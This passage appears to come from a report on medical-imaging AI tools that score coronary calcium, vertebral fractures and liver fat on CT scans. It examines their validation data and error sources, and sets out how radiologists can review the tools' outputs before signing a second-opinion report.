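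Scans that a tool refuses can contain disease. Nanox's *TCT 2026 Clinical Data Reveals 84% Reporting Gap in Aortic Valve Calcification* (2026) describes a test of an uncleared tool that looks for calcium in a heart valve. The tool could not evaluate 56 of 496 scans, and experts who checked those 56 by hand found calcium in 16. Among the scans it did evaluate, the tool found 169 of 172 cases, a sensitivity of 98.3%. Counting the 16 refused cases as missed lowers the sensitivity to 89.9%. The lower figure is more relevant to a patient who hasn't yet uploaded a scan, because the tool may be unable to evaluate it. The same calculation would be useful for the three tools on the platform.

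A service can prevent most of the confusion by recording the software version, settings, series analysed and response in a separate entry for each tool and each scan. The version matters because the 2021 calcium tool put every score from 0 to 99 in its "low" category, so an old "low" result may mean no calcium. The settings matter because users of the newer version can move the boundaries between the low, medium and high categories (Nanox, 2024).

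If a tool refuses a series, someone should also look for a better one, and a failed analysis should be run again. If neither helps, the signed report should state which tool produced no result. Otherwise, the 62-year-old would read about her arteries and liver, find no mention of her bones, and reasonably conclude that they were fine.

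## Measuring calcium, bone and liver, and how accurate the measurements are

After a scan passes the input check, the three Nanox tools follow the same steps. A neural network finds and outlines the organ. The software then uses simple arithmetic to turn the pixels inside the outline into a score, a height or an average density, and compares the result with a threshold to determine whether to flag it.

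Errors can arise in either part. Air-filled lung measures roughly −800 HU, so if 5% of a region meant for a 60 HU liver falls in the lung, the average drops to 17 HU and a healthy liver looks severely fatty. A radiologist can spot this if the image shows the region. An error is much harder to notice when the region is in the right place but the scan is misleading, for example because the heart was moving.

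### From bright pixels to a calcium score

HealthCCSng outlines the heart and then looks for calcium in the coronary arteries. By default it counts only pixels of at least 130 HU. Without contrast agent, blood and heart muscle measure around 40 HU, so ordinary image noise seldom raises them to that level. Calcium in a heart valve or the wall of the aorta also reaches 130 HU and lies close to the coronary arteries, so the software has to distinguish it from coronary calcium.

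The usual way to turn those spots into a number is the Agatston score, named after the cardiologist Arthur Agatston. For each calcified spot on each slice,

contribution = area in mm² × density weight

The weight depends on the brightest pixel in the spot. It is 1 for 130–199 HU, 2 for 200–299, 3 for 300–399 and 4 for 400 or more. The score is the sum of all contributions. A patient with three spots might have the following result.

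| Spot | Area | Brightest pixel | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 mm² | 250 HU | 2 | 12 |
| Second | 8 mm² | 420 HU | 4 | 32 |
| Third | 4 mm² | 180 HU | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 48 |

Because the weight jumps at fixed values, a small change in brightness can affect the score. If noise raises the third spot's brightest pixel from 180 to 205 HU, the spot's contribution doubles.

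Slice thickness matters even more for small plaques because each pixel shows the average density through the slice's full thickness. A 1 mm thick plaque that measures 400 HU, surrounded by tissue at 40 HU, appears at its full 400 HU on a 1 mm slice. On a 3 mm slice it averages (400 + 2 × 40) / 3 = 160 HU, which still counts but with the lowest weight. On a 5 mm slice it averages 112 HU, which is below the threshold, so the software finds no calcium. The current version of HealthCCSng accepts 5 mm slices. Nanox included some in its test, but the FDA's published summary gives no separate accuracy figure for them.

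HealthCCSng places the score in one of four categories: zero, low (1–99), medium (100–399) or high (400 or more). These categories are common for Agatston scores, but the summary doesn't include the software's formula, so it is uncertain whether it uses Agatston's weights. The software also shows the slices on which it found calcium and marks the calcified areas.

### Agreement on the calcium category

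To test the tool, Nanox had three US radiologists sort the scans into the same four categories. The reference for each scan was the category that at least two of them chose. The software matched the reference in 89.46% of the 427 scans for which it returned a result. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the choice of scans, was 86.15% to 92.21%. Nanox had required the lower end to be above 85%.

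The summary doesn't give the number of scans in each category, but the counts in the table match its percentages and add up to 427.

| Radiologists' category | Scans | Same category from software | Agreement | Nanox's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 172 | 149 | 86.63% | 85% |
| Low | 81 | 71 | 87.65% | 85% |
| Medium | 87 | 76 | 87.36% | 76% |
| High | 87 | 86 | 98.85% | 60% |

The software was most reliable on scans with a lot of calcium. Of the 172 scans on which the radiologists saw none, it reported calcium on 23, or about one in seven. Some of these may have been real specks that the radiologists missed, but they count as errors in the test. For a patient, the difference between no calcium and some can matter more than any other difference on the scale.

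Nanox also reports a correlation of 0.959 between the software's scores and the reference scores. A high correlation shows that the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but the scores themselves can still differ. A tool that reported double the reference score for every patient would have a perfect correlation of 1 and would put many patients in the wrong category.

### The same patients with and without gating

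The radiologists and the software assessed the same non-gated images, so their agreement can't show how much calcium those images missed. The coronary arteries move with every heartbeat, and on a non-gated scan this movement can blur a small plaque until its pixels drop below 130 HU, or spread a bright one over a larger area. A gated scan reduces the blur by using images from a part of the heartbeat when the heart moves little.

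Nanox ran HealthCCSng on gated and non-gated scans from 100 patients. In the table, the rows show the patients' categories on the gated scan, and the columns show their categories on the non-gated scan.

| Gated scan | Non-gated: 0 | Non-gated: 1–99 | Non-gated: 100–399 | Non-gated: 400 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 1–99 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| 100–399 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 22 |
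| 400 or more | 0 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 21 | 29 | 100 |

The two scans gave the same calcium category for 68 of the 100 patients. In 26 of the other 32, the non-gated category was lower, so when routine chest CT disagreed with the gated scan, it usually understated the calcium. Only one patient's category differed by more than one level. Of the 33 patients in the top gated category, six were one level lower on the non-gated scan and none were lower than that.

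A score of zero was the least reliable result. Of the 28 patients who scored zero on the non-gated scan, 12 had calcium on the gated one, all with low scores (1–99). A low score on the non-gated scan was also uncertain, because 8 of the 22 patients with one scored at least 100 on the gated scan. High scores were much more reliable. Of the 29 patients with a high score on the non-gated scan, 27 were also in the top category on the gated scan, and the other two were one category below.

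The share of misleading zeros, 43% in this sample, depends on how many people have no calcium. Only 18 people here had none on the gated scan. If there had been three times as many, and the software had performed equally well on them, 12 of 60 zeros (20%) would have been wrong. The share could be lower still in a young group with healthy arteries.

Another weakness of this comparison is that the software scored both scans. If it misses the same plaque in both, or mistakes the same valve calcium for coronary calcium, the error appears in the table as agreement. A radiologist's score for the gated scans would have been a better reference. The summary omits how Nanox chose the 100 patients and how much time passed between their two scans. It includes a warning to users that calcium scoring is less accurate on non-gated scans than on gated ones.

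### Vertebral height and bone density

HealthOST outlines the vertebrae, names them and measures each one's height in three places: at the front (anterior), in the middle and at the back (posterior). Most osteoporotic fractures lower the front or the middle more than the back, so the software uses the back as its yardstick:

height loss = 1 − (smaller of anterior and middle height ÷ posterior height)

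For a vertebra with heights of 19 mm at the front, 21 mm in the middle and 25 mm at the back, the height loss is 1 − 19/25, or 24%. By default the software highlights vertebrae with more than 20% height loss, so it would highlight this one. Each installation can be set to a different threshold from a list.

The formula underestimates height loss when the whole vertebra collapses evenly. If the three heights are 15, 15 and 16 mm, the calculated loss is only 6%, even though the vertebrae above and below may be 25 mm tall. HealthOST therefore also displays vertebrae that differ markedly in height from their neighbours. The formula can also wrongly suggest a fracture, because some people have slightly wedge-shaped vertebrae that never fractured. A radiologist has to decide what caused the shape that the software measures.

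For bone density, HealthOST averages the HU values in a block of the spongy bone inside each vertebra, away from the dense outer layer. It highlights averages below a threshold, which is again selected from a list for each installation. The same result could therefore be highlighted at one service but not at another with a different threshold.

Nanox tested the tool on 150 scans containing 1,425 vertebrae, using measurements by three US radiologists as the reference. According to Innolitics' copy of the summary, the software gave 91.49% of the vertebrae the same name as the radiologists did, and roughly 120 a different name. Vertebrae are difficult to count on a scan that shows only part of the spine, and one counting error can shift every name by a level. If a fractured vertebra is misnamed, a doctor who compares the report with a later scan might look at the wrong bone.

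The summary gives 95% limits of agreement for the measurements themselves. To calculate these, researchers subtract the reference value from the software's value for each vertebra, average the differences, and add and subtract 1.96 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall between the limits. For height loss, the limits were −7.98 and 7.36 percentage points, so a software reading of 24% is compatible with a radiologists' value of about 17% to 32%. The software would not have highlighted a vertebra with a value in the lower part of that range.

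The software and the radiologists agreed in 91.28% of cases on whether vertebral height loss was above or below 20%. Most disagreements were probably about vertebrae close to that threshold.

The limits for bone density were −20.83 and 18.29 HU, so a reading of 100 HU is compatible with a radiologists' value of about 82 to 121 HU. This range was wider than Nanox's goal. It spans 39.1 HU, and the range between the radiologists themselves (−21.17 to 17.19 HU) spans 38.4 HU, so it is fairer to call the two equal than to call the software's limits superior, as the summary does. Much of the uncertainty, for both the software and radiologists, comes from choosing where in the vertebra to measure.

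The tool did no worse with cross-sections, its back-up input. For the 33 scans of this kind, the limits for bone density were narrower, from −15.78 to 12.21 HU, and agreement on the 20% line was 91.89%. This is somewhat reassuring for patients who upload only cross-sections, although 33 scans is a small sample.

### Liver density and contrast agent

HealthFLD outlines the liver, places up to three regions inside it and reports their mean density. On a scan without contrast agent, it highlights a result below 40 HU. If it recognises that the scan was taken in the portal venous phase, it raises this threshold to 75 HU.

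The phase matters because of the liver's blood supply. After an injection into an arm vein, some iodine reaches the liver through its artery within about half a minute. But around three-quarters of the liver's blood comes through the portal vein, after passing through the bowel and spleen. The liver is therefore brightest a little over a minute after the injection, in the portal venous phase, when hospitals take many abdominal scans.

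Fat takes up hardly any iodine, but the liver tissue around it does. A fatty liver of 30 HU might rise to 70 HU in this phase. It would still be darker than a healthy liver, which might reach 100 HU or more, but a threshold of 40 HU would miss it. The higher threshold of 75 HU allows for this rise, though the summary doesn't explain why Nanox chose that number.

A single threshold can't suit every patient, because the rise in liver attenuation after the contrast injection depends on the amount of iodine, the patient's weight and the timing of the scan. Suppose two livers both measure 35 HU before the injection. If one rises by 30 HU and the other by 45 HU, they end at 65 and 80 HU, and the software highlights only the first, although both contain the same amount of fat.

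The software can also get the phase wrong and so compare a correctly measured density with the wrong threshold. In Nanox's test of 250 scans, half of them with contrast agent, the software matched the reference on whether a scan was in the portal venous phase in 95.98% of cases, so it got about ten wrong. If it mistakes a scan without contrast agent for a portal venous one, it will highlight a healthy liver of 60 HU. If it fails to recognise the portal venous phase, it will treat the fatty liver at 70 HU as normal.

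Three US radiologists supplied the reference densities for this test. The software agreed with them in 95.98% of cases on whether the liver was below 40 HU, and in 98.39% on whether it was below 50 HU. Its limits of agreement were −7.80 and 7.00 HU, within the ±10 HU that Nanox had set as acceptable. The FDA summary thus supports the claim that the software's density readings are fairly close to radiologists' readings. However, when the software reads 36 HU, the radiologists' value could be anywhere from about 29 to 44 HU, so it could be above or below the 40 HU threshold.

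There is no agreement figure for the 75 HU threshold, although the software uses it for many abdominal scans. The figure for 40 HU is not a substitute, because most livers on a portal venous scan are above 40 HU whether they are fatty or not. The software and the radiologists would agree on these livers almost automatically, which may have raised the overall agreement.

### Agreement with radiologists and accuracy for disease

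Nanox enriched the samples for all three tests, which means it deliberately included many abnormal scans. This is a sensible way to test a measurement, because 400 consecutive patients might include only a few with very high calcium scores. But enriched samples can't show how often an AI finding will be right in practice, since this depends on how common the disease is among the people who send in scans.

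In the calcium test, the radiologists saw calcium on 255 scans and none on 172, and about nine in ten of the software's calcium findings agreed with theirs. That share would be lower in a group where fewer people have calcium. Suppose the software analyses scans of 1,000 younger people, of whom 100 have calcium. If it wrongly reports calcium in one of every seven or eight people without it, as it did in the test, it will produce about 120 false findings and at most 100 true ones, so fewer than half of its calcium findings will be right.

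The reference standards also limit what these tests can show, because in each test radiologists measured or judged the same images as the software. If a thin plaque disappears in a 5 mm slice, both will find no calcium, and the result will count as a success. If a scanner reads every density 10 HU too high, the software's and the radiologists' measurements will both be too high. Close agreement shows that the software can replace a tedious manual measurement, but it does not show whether the patient has the disease.

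For the liver, the two can differ considerably. Doctors usually call a liver fatty once it is about 5% fat. By the rough mixing calculation used earlier, 5% fat lowers a 60 HU liver only to 52 HU, and it takes about 12.5% to reach 40 HU. The software can therefore measure a patient's liver density correctly and still not highlight mild fatty liver. Iron deposits and the heart drug amiodarone make the liver denser and can hide fat. The clearance excludes using HealthFLD to diagnose fatty liver disease or assess its risk. Testing the software against magnetic resonance imaging, which can measure fat more directly, would be more useful to patients than another comparison with radiologists' density measurements.

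An older fracture tool from the same developer did less well at identifying patients with fractures. NICE's *HealthVCF for detecting vertebral compression fractures on CT scans* (2021) describes an Australian study of 207 people over 50. An expert radiologist, who did not know the software's results, found vertebral fractures in 16.5% of them, or about 34 people. HealthVCF detected 59% of the fractures, about 20, compared with the 38% mentioned in the original reports, and raised about 10 false alarms. The study appeared only as a conference abstract, and HealthVCF was designed for moderate and severe fractures, which may account for some of the misses. The result doesn't apply to HealthOST, a later product, but it shows why 91% agreement on a 20% height threshold should not be read as a 91% chance of finding a fracture.

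The same NICE briefing covers one of the few studies that checked which patients later broke a bone. Researchers applied HealthVCF and two unfinished bone tools to old scans of 48,227 people in Israel and compared the predictions with fractures over the next five years. Together, the tools identified 66.5% of the people who went on to have a major osteoporotic fracture and correctly classified 64.7% of those who didn't. This was about as good as FRAX without a bone density measurement. FRAX is a risk calculator based on questions about age, weight, earlier fractures and similar factors. The company funded the study. Since FRAX is free, the software's main advantage would be that it can run automatically on people whose fracture risk nobody has thought to assess.

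*Comp2Comp* (Rao, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source package from Stanford whose bone module estimates density in the lumbar vertebrae. The researchers compared it with an independent test, DXA, the low-dose X-ray that doctors use to diagnose osteoporosis, in 371 patients who had CT and DXA within six months of each other. DXA results come as a T-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for healthy young adults. The researchers counted any score below −1 as low.

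The module found 128 of the 158 patients with low density, a sensitivity of 81.0%, and correctly classified 167 of the 213 others, a specificity of 78.4%. Of its 174 positive results, 128 (73.6%) were right, in a group where 43% had low density. These figures are lower than the 90% agreement with radiologists, but they are closer to what a patient wants to know. They apply to mild bone loss, because the usual limit for osteoporosis is a T-score of −2.5. DXA is also an imperfect reference, since arthritis in the spine can make weak bones look dense.

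Rao and colleagues also reported results by subgroup, some of which were worse than the average. Specificity was 66.7% on slices thicker than 3 mm and 62.1% in people aged 70 or over. It was 67.6% with one common image filter on Philips scanners, but the confidence interval was wide, from about 55% to 79%, so the low figure could be due to chance. The module calibrates each scan against the patient's own fat and the surrounding air to limit such differences. A comparable test of HealthOST against DXA, with results by scanner and filter, would help a service decide which uploads to trust.

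### Broader tools in 2026

By late 2026, several developers offered tools that measure more than calcium, vertebrae and liver density, or that work on scans the Nanox tools reject. None of these tools is known to be part of Second Opinions.

AI-CVD, from the Texas company HeartLung, received clearance in December 2025. It scores calcium in the coronary arteries, the aorta and two heart valves, and measures the heart chambers, the fat around the heart, the large vessels, the lungs, the liver, bone, muscle and body fat. For the liver, Nanox's HealthFLD reports an average HU value, whereas AI-CVD estimates the percentage of the liver that is below 40 HU, which is useful when values vary across the liver. If half of a liver measures 60 HU and the other half 30 HU, the average is an unremarkable 45 HU, but AI-CVD should report that about half the liver is below 40 HU.

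HeartLung tested the calcium module on 913 consecutive scans from three community imaging centres and compared the results with manual Agatston scores. Consecutive scans are closer to everyday practice than an enriched sample, but these were all done for calcium screening, so the test doesn't show how well the module performs on ordinary chest CTs. The summary reproduced in Innolitics' *AI-CVD* gives no agreement figures for this test, only a statement that the results demonstrated "comparative safety and effectiveness". For several other modules, it describes the agreement as acceptable without giving a number. A buyer would have to ask HeartLung for the data.

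More measurements also mean more chances for error. If each of ten independent measurements wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people, about 40% of healthy people would receive at least one false finding. Real measurements are not fully independent, so the true figure would differ, but a service that switches on every module should expect its radiologists to reject many results. AI-CVD doesn't let users correct an outline, so radiologists can only accept or reject it.

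Bunkerhill's tool measures calcium on chest scans with contrast agent, which HealthCCSng doesn't cover. The 130 HU rule doesn't work on these scans because the iodine in the contrast agent lifts the blood above the threshold too. Bunkerhill instead trained a neural network to recognise the calcium, and the tool reports its volume in cubic millimetres rather than an Agatston score. A doctor therefore can't place a result of 150 mm³, for example, in the Agatston categories that most cardiologists know: 0, 1–99, 100–399 and 400 or more.

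Innolitics' *Bunkerhill Contrast CAC* gives a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 92.9% for the presence of calcium. The measured amount is less certain, with limits of agreement of −249.13 and 198.32 mm³. If these limits applied at every volume, a reading of 100 mm³ could mean anything from no calcium to 300 mm³ or more. Large volumes usually produce the largest differences, so small readings may well be more precise than this suggests. The published figures also contain an error. The average difference is given as +25.41 mm³, but the midpoint of the two limits is about −25.4 mm³. One of the signs must be wrong, so it is unclear whether the software tends to overestimate or underestimate.

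In a second test, Bunkerhill compared the tool's result on a contrast scan with the calcium volume measured on a non-contrast scan of the same patient. This is a stronger design because contrast agent can't interfere with the measurement on the second scan. For 50 patients, the average difference was −4.36 mm³ and the limits were −76.63 and 67.91 mm³. The tool seems accurate enough for informing a patient that calcium is present, and roughly whether there is a little or a lot.

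Bunkerhill's software may be easier to sell than earlier tools. AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA clears Bunkerhill’s AI for chest CT* reports that Medicare introduced a billing code and payment for software analysis of coronary and valve calcium on chest CT in hospital outpatient departments from 1 April 2026. This would not help patients who pay an online service directly.

Bunkerhill also markets Comp2Comp's bone module and another that measures the abdominal aorta. Both have clearance, but the free Comp2Comp platform does not. The aortic module measures the aorta at its widest point, because a diameter above 30 mm indicates an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. On 258 scans, its result differed from the average of three radiologists' measurements by 1.6 mm on average. The average error was 2.2 mm on scans with an aneurysm and 1.2 mm on those without. A reading of 29 mm is therefore too close to the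 limit to dismiss. Some of the researchers work for Bunkerhill, but anyone can download the code and repeat the test on their own scans, which is not possible with the Nanox tools.

Research models don't start from a fixed list of measurements. *Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk* introduces Percival, a model trained on more than 400,000 pairs of CT scans and reports from the Penn Medicine BioBank, a research collection in Philadelphia. One network turns each scan into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each report. Training adjusts both networks until a scan's list is similar to that of its own report and different from those of other patients' reports. The model can then relate patterns in a new scan to descriptions of disease, even where nobody has written a formula such as the one for height loss.

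This makes Percival more flexible than HealthCCSng or HealthOST, but also harder to check. A radiologist can remeasure a vertebra and recalculate the 24%, but has no equally simple way to recalculate a match between two long lists of numbers. Learning from reports also has a drawback for opportunistic findings. Reports often omit coronary calcium, so a model may learn to match a scan showing calcified arteries with text that doesn't mention them.

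Merlin, a similar model for abdominal CT, gives an idea of how well such software can predict disease. It was trained on scans, reports and diagnosis codes from Stanford, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*. Its developers tested how well it could predict which healthy patients would develop one of six chronic conditions, including diabetes and cardiovascular disease, within five years. AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* gives an average score of 0.757, which means the model would rank a patient who will develop the condition above one who won't about three times in four. The reports Merlin wrote tended to leave out abnormal findings.

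## Reviewing an AI finding before it enters the report

Once the software has finished, the reviewing radiologist decides which of its results can go into the signed report. Suppose a 66-year-old woman sends in a chest CT without contrast agent, which she had only because of a cough. All three Nanox tools analyse it and return a calcium score of 130 (medium), a height loss of 24% in the eighth thoracic vertebra (T8) and a liver density of 38 HU. Taken at face value, these results mean that she has diseased arteries, a fractured spine and a fatty liver.

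### The review, step by step

A careful review of her scan could go like this.

1. Read the scan unaided. The radiologist goes through all the images before opening the AI output and notes what the arteries, spine and liver look like. Normal impressions count too, such as "no visible calcium". If the system saves these notes with the time, the service can later show that they came first.

2. Open the AI output and confirm the patient and series. Intake staff have already matched the files to the patient, but a radiologist with two cases open can still look at the wrong result. The series matters because the software may have measured thick slices while the radiologist was reading thin ones.

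3. Check the outline. The software's marks and regions should lie on the intended organ and contain nothing else.

4. Repeat a doubtful measurement. A result is doubtful if it is close to a threshold, contradicts the notes from the unaided reading or comes from a badly placed region. The woman's liver is only 2 HU below the 40 HU threshold, so the radiologist draws new regions without looking at the software's number again, and gets 37 HU.

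5. Compare with earlier scans and the first report. A vertebra that had the same shape five years ago has not recently collapsed. Coronary calcium rarely goes away, so a fall from 150 to zero suggests an error or a difference between the scans. Liver densities are comparable only if both scans are from the same contrast phase. The first report may also mention a stent that the patient left out of the questionnaire.

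6. Accept, correct or reject the result, and record why. A few words are enough, such as "valve calcium counted". If the images don't allow a decision, the radiologist should record that instead of guessing. If the tool doesn't allow corrections, the radiologist has to reject the result and enter their own measurement.

Results in the normal range need the same steps.

### Errors in the calcium score

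The woman's score of 130 comes from four marked spots. Three lie along the artery at the front of the heart and contribute 48. The fourth is on the aortic valve and contributes 82. The radiologist removes this spot from the score, and the corrected score of 48 moves her from the medium category to the low one. The valve calcium may still be worth mentioning, because heavy calcification can narrow the valve.

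The radiologist scrolls through the neighbouring slices to tell coronary plaque from valve calcium. Coronary plaque follows a vessel through the fat on the heart's surface, while aortic valve calcium lies inside the root of the aorta. Calcium in the ring around the mitral valve is harder to recognise because the circumflex coronary artery runs right beside it.

*Validation of deep learning-based fully automated coronary artery calcium scoring* examined non-gated chest CTs from patients with cancer. In 85 cases with unusually large disagreements, the researchers found 90 mismatched spots. In 10 of these, the software had mistaken calcium in the aortic wall or aortic valve for coronary calcium. It had made the same mistake with one spot in the mitral ring and three streaks caused by the beating heart.

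In another 36, it had found real coronary calcium but named the wrong artery, nearly always the left main artery instead of the branch at the front of the heart. The error doesn't change the total score, but it could alarm a doctor because the left main artery supplies most of the left side of the heart.

The software had missed the other 40 spots. Of these, 31 were in the right coronary artery or the circumflex, which both move a lot with each heartbeat, so these two arteries deserve particularly careful review.

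A missed plaque is harder to notice than a wrongly marked valve. According to the FDA summary, HealthCCSng provides no images when the score is zero, so the radiologist has to search the whole heart.

Radiologists cannot correct some AI errors from the same images. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of fully automated deep-learning-based coronary artery calcium scoring*, tested another company's software on 851 non-gated scans and used scores from gated scans as the reference. The software put 146 patients in the wrong category, including 135 in a category that was too low. The table groups these errors by cause.

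| Cause | Patients | Could a radiologist see the error on the non-gated scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium partly lost in the image | 91 | Unlikely |
| Calcium completely lost in the image | 23 | No |
| Software failed to detect the calcium | 21 | Yes |
| Motion blur counted as extra calcium | 6 | Often |
| Calcium in the aorta or a valve counted | 3 | Yes |
| Sharpened edge of the heart counted | 2 | Yes |

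The researchers did not test the judgement in the last column. If it is right, a perfect review would have corrected at most 32 of the 146 errors, or about one in five. The share may differ for HealthCCSng. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker.

A radiologist can reject a mark on a valve by eye, but should recalculate the score with software before changing the risk category. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which visual grading of non-gated scans gave the right category only 56% to 73% of the time. In their own study, two technologists using semi-automatic scoring software agreed almost perfectly.

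Metal can cause a much larger error. HealthCCSng withholds the category when it detects possible metal from earlier heart treatment, but the radiologist still has to check for any stent it missed. If a stent covers 8 mm² on each of six slices and measures over 400 HU, it adds 8 × 4 × 6 = 192 to an Agatston score, enough on its own for the medium category. A stent usually looks like a short tube with even walls, whereas plaque is irregular. Pacemaker wires can also cause bright streaks across the arteries. The Korean part of the study excluded 49 patients with stent or wire artefacts, so the table probably understates this problem.

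If there is a stent, the radiologist should reject the score, because the number would mostly measure metal.

### Errors in the spine

The software flagged the woman's T8 vertebra because its front is 24% shorter than its back. On the side view, the radiologist sees that T7 and T9 are also slightly wedged. The endplates, the upper and lower surfaces of each vertebra, are smooth in all three. A scan from five years ago shows the same shapes. This is a normal variation, so the radiologist rejects the finding.

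Wedging was by far the most common cause of false alarms in the Toronto test of HealthOST, which had 590 usable scans. *Clinical Validation of Commercial AI Software* reports that the tool flagged 146 patients whose vertebrae were wedged because of normal curvature or arthritis. It flagged another 43 because of irregular endplates. Many of these irregularities are harmless, such as Schmorl's nodes, which are small dents where disc material has pushed into the bone.

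An AI-flagged fracture in T1, the top vertebra of the chest, warrants particular suspicion when T1 lies at the edge of the image. The tool raised 36 false alarms there and found only one confirmed fracture. In seven patients with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, it often misnumbered the vertebrae or flagged fractures that were not there.

Other tools seem to need less correction. In *Deep learning-driven incidental detection of vertebral fractures in cancer patients*, two expert radiologists confirmed 436 of 501 flagged cases, so they rejected about one in eight. *Development and multi-center validation of a software program, Ofeye 3.0* reports false alarms in 6 of 137 people with arthritic wedging. The three studies covered different patients and counted errors differently, so their results can't be used to rank the products. But the Ofeye result suggests that software can learn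 to recognise wedging, which a simple height formula can't do.

A tumour can also make a vertebra collapse. When the height loss is real, the radiologist therefore has to look for destroyed bone or a mass next to the spine before attributing it to weak bones.

The radiologist checks a vertebra's name by counting from the top on a chest scan and from the sacrum, at the base of the spine, on an abdominal scan. The lowest pair of ribs normally belongs to T12, but some people have an extra pair or a vertebra with features of two regions. In *Gender-, Age- and Region-Specific Characterization of Vertebral Bone Microstructure*, a radiologist checked automatic labels and outlines in 376 patients and corrected 53 vertebrae. Schmorl's nodes affected 33 of these, and other causes included vertebrae with mixed features. If the scan shows neither end of the spine, the report should say how the radiologist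 counted.

The region used to measure bone density should contain only spongy bone. A collapsed vertebra can appear falsely dense because the same mineral now fills less space, so its neighbours are better for measuring density. Surgical cement or a patch of unusually dense bone can also make the reading falsely high.

### Errors in the liver density

If two of HealthFLD's three regions measure 60 HU and the third lies on a cyst of 5 HU, the mean is 42 HU, so a healthy liver appears close to the threshold for fat.

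A blood vessel filled with contrast agent can mask fatty liver by raising the average HU of the measured region. In the portal venous phase, a fatty liver might measure 70 HU and the blood in its large veins 180 HU. If a vein fills a tenth of the region, the average rises to 81 HU, which is above the software's 75 HU threshold for fatty liver.

If the output doesn't show which regions the AI measured, the radiologist should measure the liver again. Fat can be patchy, so the radiologist should measure several regions, away from vessels, lesions and the outer edge.

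The radiologist should also confirm the contrast phase from how bright the vessels are. Without contrast agent, blood is slightly darker than a healthy liver. About half a minute after the injection, the aorta is very bright but the veins inside the liver are not. In the portal venous phase, those veins are bright too. The series name in the header can help, but it may describe the planned scan instead of what the images show.

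A radiologist who overlooks the contrast phase can misapply a published threshold. AuntMinnie's *Nanox gets FDA nod for HealthFLD liver attenuation software* cites a study of nearly 3,000 patients in which HealthFLD had a sensitivity of 77.8% and a specificity of 93.2% at a threshold of 80 HU. Diagnostic Imaging adds that these figures are for moderate fatty liver on contrast-enhanced scans. Without contrast, the same threshold would label nearly every healthy liver fatty.

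In the study, the tool missed more than one in five moderate cases. It now uses a lower threshold, 75 HU, so it would miss at least as many on the same scans. A radiologist shouldn't write "no fatty liver" just because the software did not highlight the result.

### When the radiologist sees the AI output

The review above starts with an unaided reading, but services can use the software at other points.

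| Arrangement | In its favour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI after the unaided reading | The radiologist forms an independent view, and disagreements stand out | It takes more time |
| AI alongside the reading | Measurements are available while the radiologist looks at the organ | Marks on the image can steer attention |
| AI drafts the report first | Less dictation, and the draft can serve as a checklist | The radiologist starts from the software's conclusions |
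| AI after sign-off | The reading stays unaided, and only disagreements need another look | The patient may already have the report |

Showing the output alongside the images is convenient for measurements that a radiologist would otherwise make by hand, but it risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without enough checking. Once the software has marked T8, the radiologist can no longer assess that vertebra independently and may search the unmarked ones less carefully.

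Two teleradiology companies use AI to draft reports. One of them, Florida-based Natoe AI (2026), says that its platform places a structured draft in the radiologist's worklist before the case opens. Its chief executive, Rakesh Deshmukh, argues that a blank report makes experts spend their time assembling text instead of exercising judgement. The company calls the text "a draft, not a diagnosis". In a later announcement, Natoe AI says that a board-certified radiologist reviews, interprets and signs every examination, though that review can begin with the software's text.

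The Indian company 5C Network describes a similar process. Its founder, Kalyan Sivasailam, told Financial Express that the software can analyse a scan in 10 to 20 seconds before a radiologist validates it. He considers omissions a bigger risk than misinterpretations, because a radiologist with a heavy workload has little attention left for secondary findings. The company says more than 400 radiologists handle over 10,000 scans a day.

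Sivasailam's argument is sound for opportunistic findings, which first reports often leave out. A draft with a line for the coronary arteries at least reminds the radiologist to look at them. But a draft that looks complete can also encourage the radiologist to stop looking early, and if the software has missed a fracture, nothing in the draft shows the omission.

Some early evidence supports using AI to draft reports. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) covers preliminary results from Aidoc, the developer of an investigational drafting tool. Reviewers who did not know which reports had involved the tool found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports with it and 4.4% without. The result comes from the company, and because it concerns whole reports, it is weak evidence about calcium scores or liver density.

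Software that runs after sign-off can compare its results with the finished report and alert the radiologist to a possible omission. 5C Network says its software also checks reports for errors. The comparison works well for a vertebral fracture because the software only has to check whether the report mentions it. It is less useful for liver density because radiologists seldom record a number for the software to compare. A service can avoid sending the patient a correction by holding the signed report until the check is finished.

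Triage software runs even earlier, but only to put urgent scans first. SimonMed, a US chain of more than 180 imaging centres, announced in December 2026 that it was introducing software from a2z Radiology AI across its CT network. The software checks abdomen-pelvis scans for 26 findings before a radiologist opens them, but doesn't write the report. If the worklist shows the suspected finding as well as the priority, the radiologist no longer reads the scan completely unaided.

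For a paid second opinion, the radiologist should normally read the scan before seeing the AI results. The scan is rarely urgent, the three Nanox tools produce only a few results to check, and the patient is paying for a fresh look. AI drafting mainly saves time for the service, which benefits the patient only if the price falls or the radiologist uses that time to look more carefully.

### What "approved by a physician" can mean

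According to Imaging Technology News, the AI results on the Second Opinions platform are "reviewed and approved" by its physicians. That could mean a physician saw the output, checked it against the images, or read the scan independently of it. The table shows which errors the physician would probably notice in each case.

| Error | Saw the output | Checked it against the images | Read the scan independently |
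|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible value, such as a liver at −300 HU | Probably | Yes | Yes, on seeing the output |
| Valve calcium counted as coronary | No | Yes | Only if the physician also checks the marks |
| Visible plaque scored as zero | No | Only after searching the whole heart | Yes |
| Plaque too blurred to see | No | No | No |

Seeing the AI output alone gives very little protection against errors. A score of 130 is plausible for a 66-year-old woman, and the radiologist cannot tell from the number that most of it comes from a valve.

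Checking the output against the images catches that error, but the software marks only what it has found, so an independent reading catches more of what it has missed. However, a physician who has noted "some coronary calcium" in an independent reading could let the wrong score of 130 stand because it seems to agree with the note. It is therefore safest to both read the scan independently and check each output against the images before approving it.

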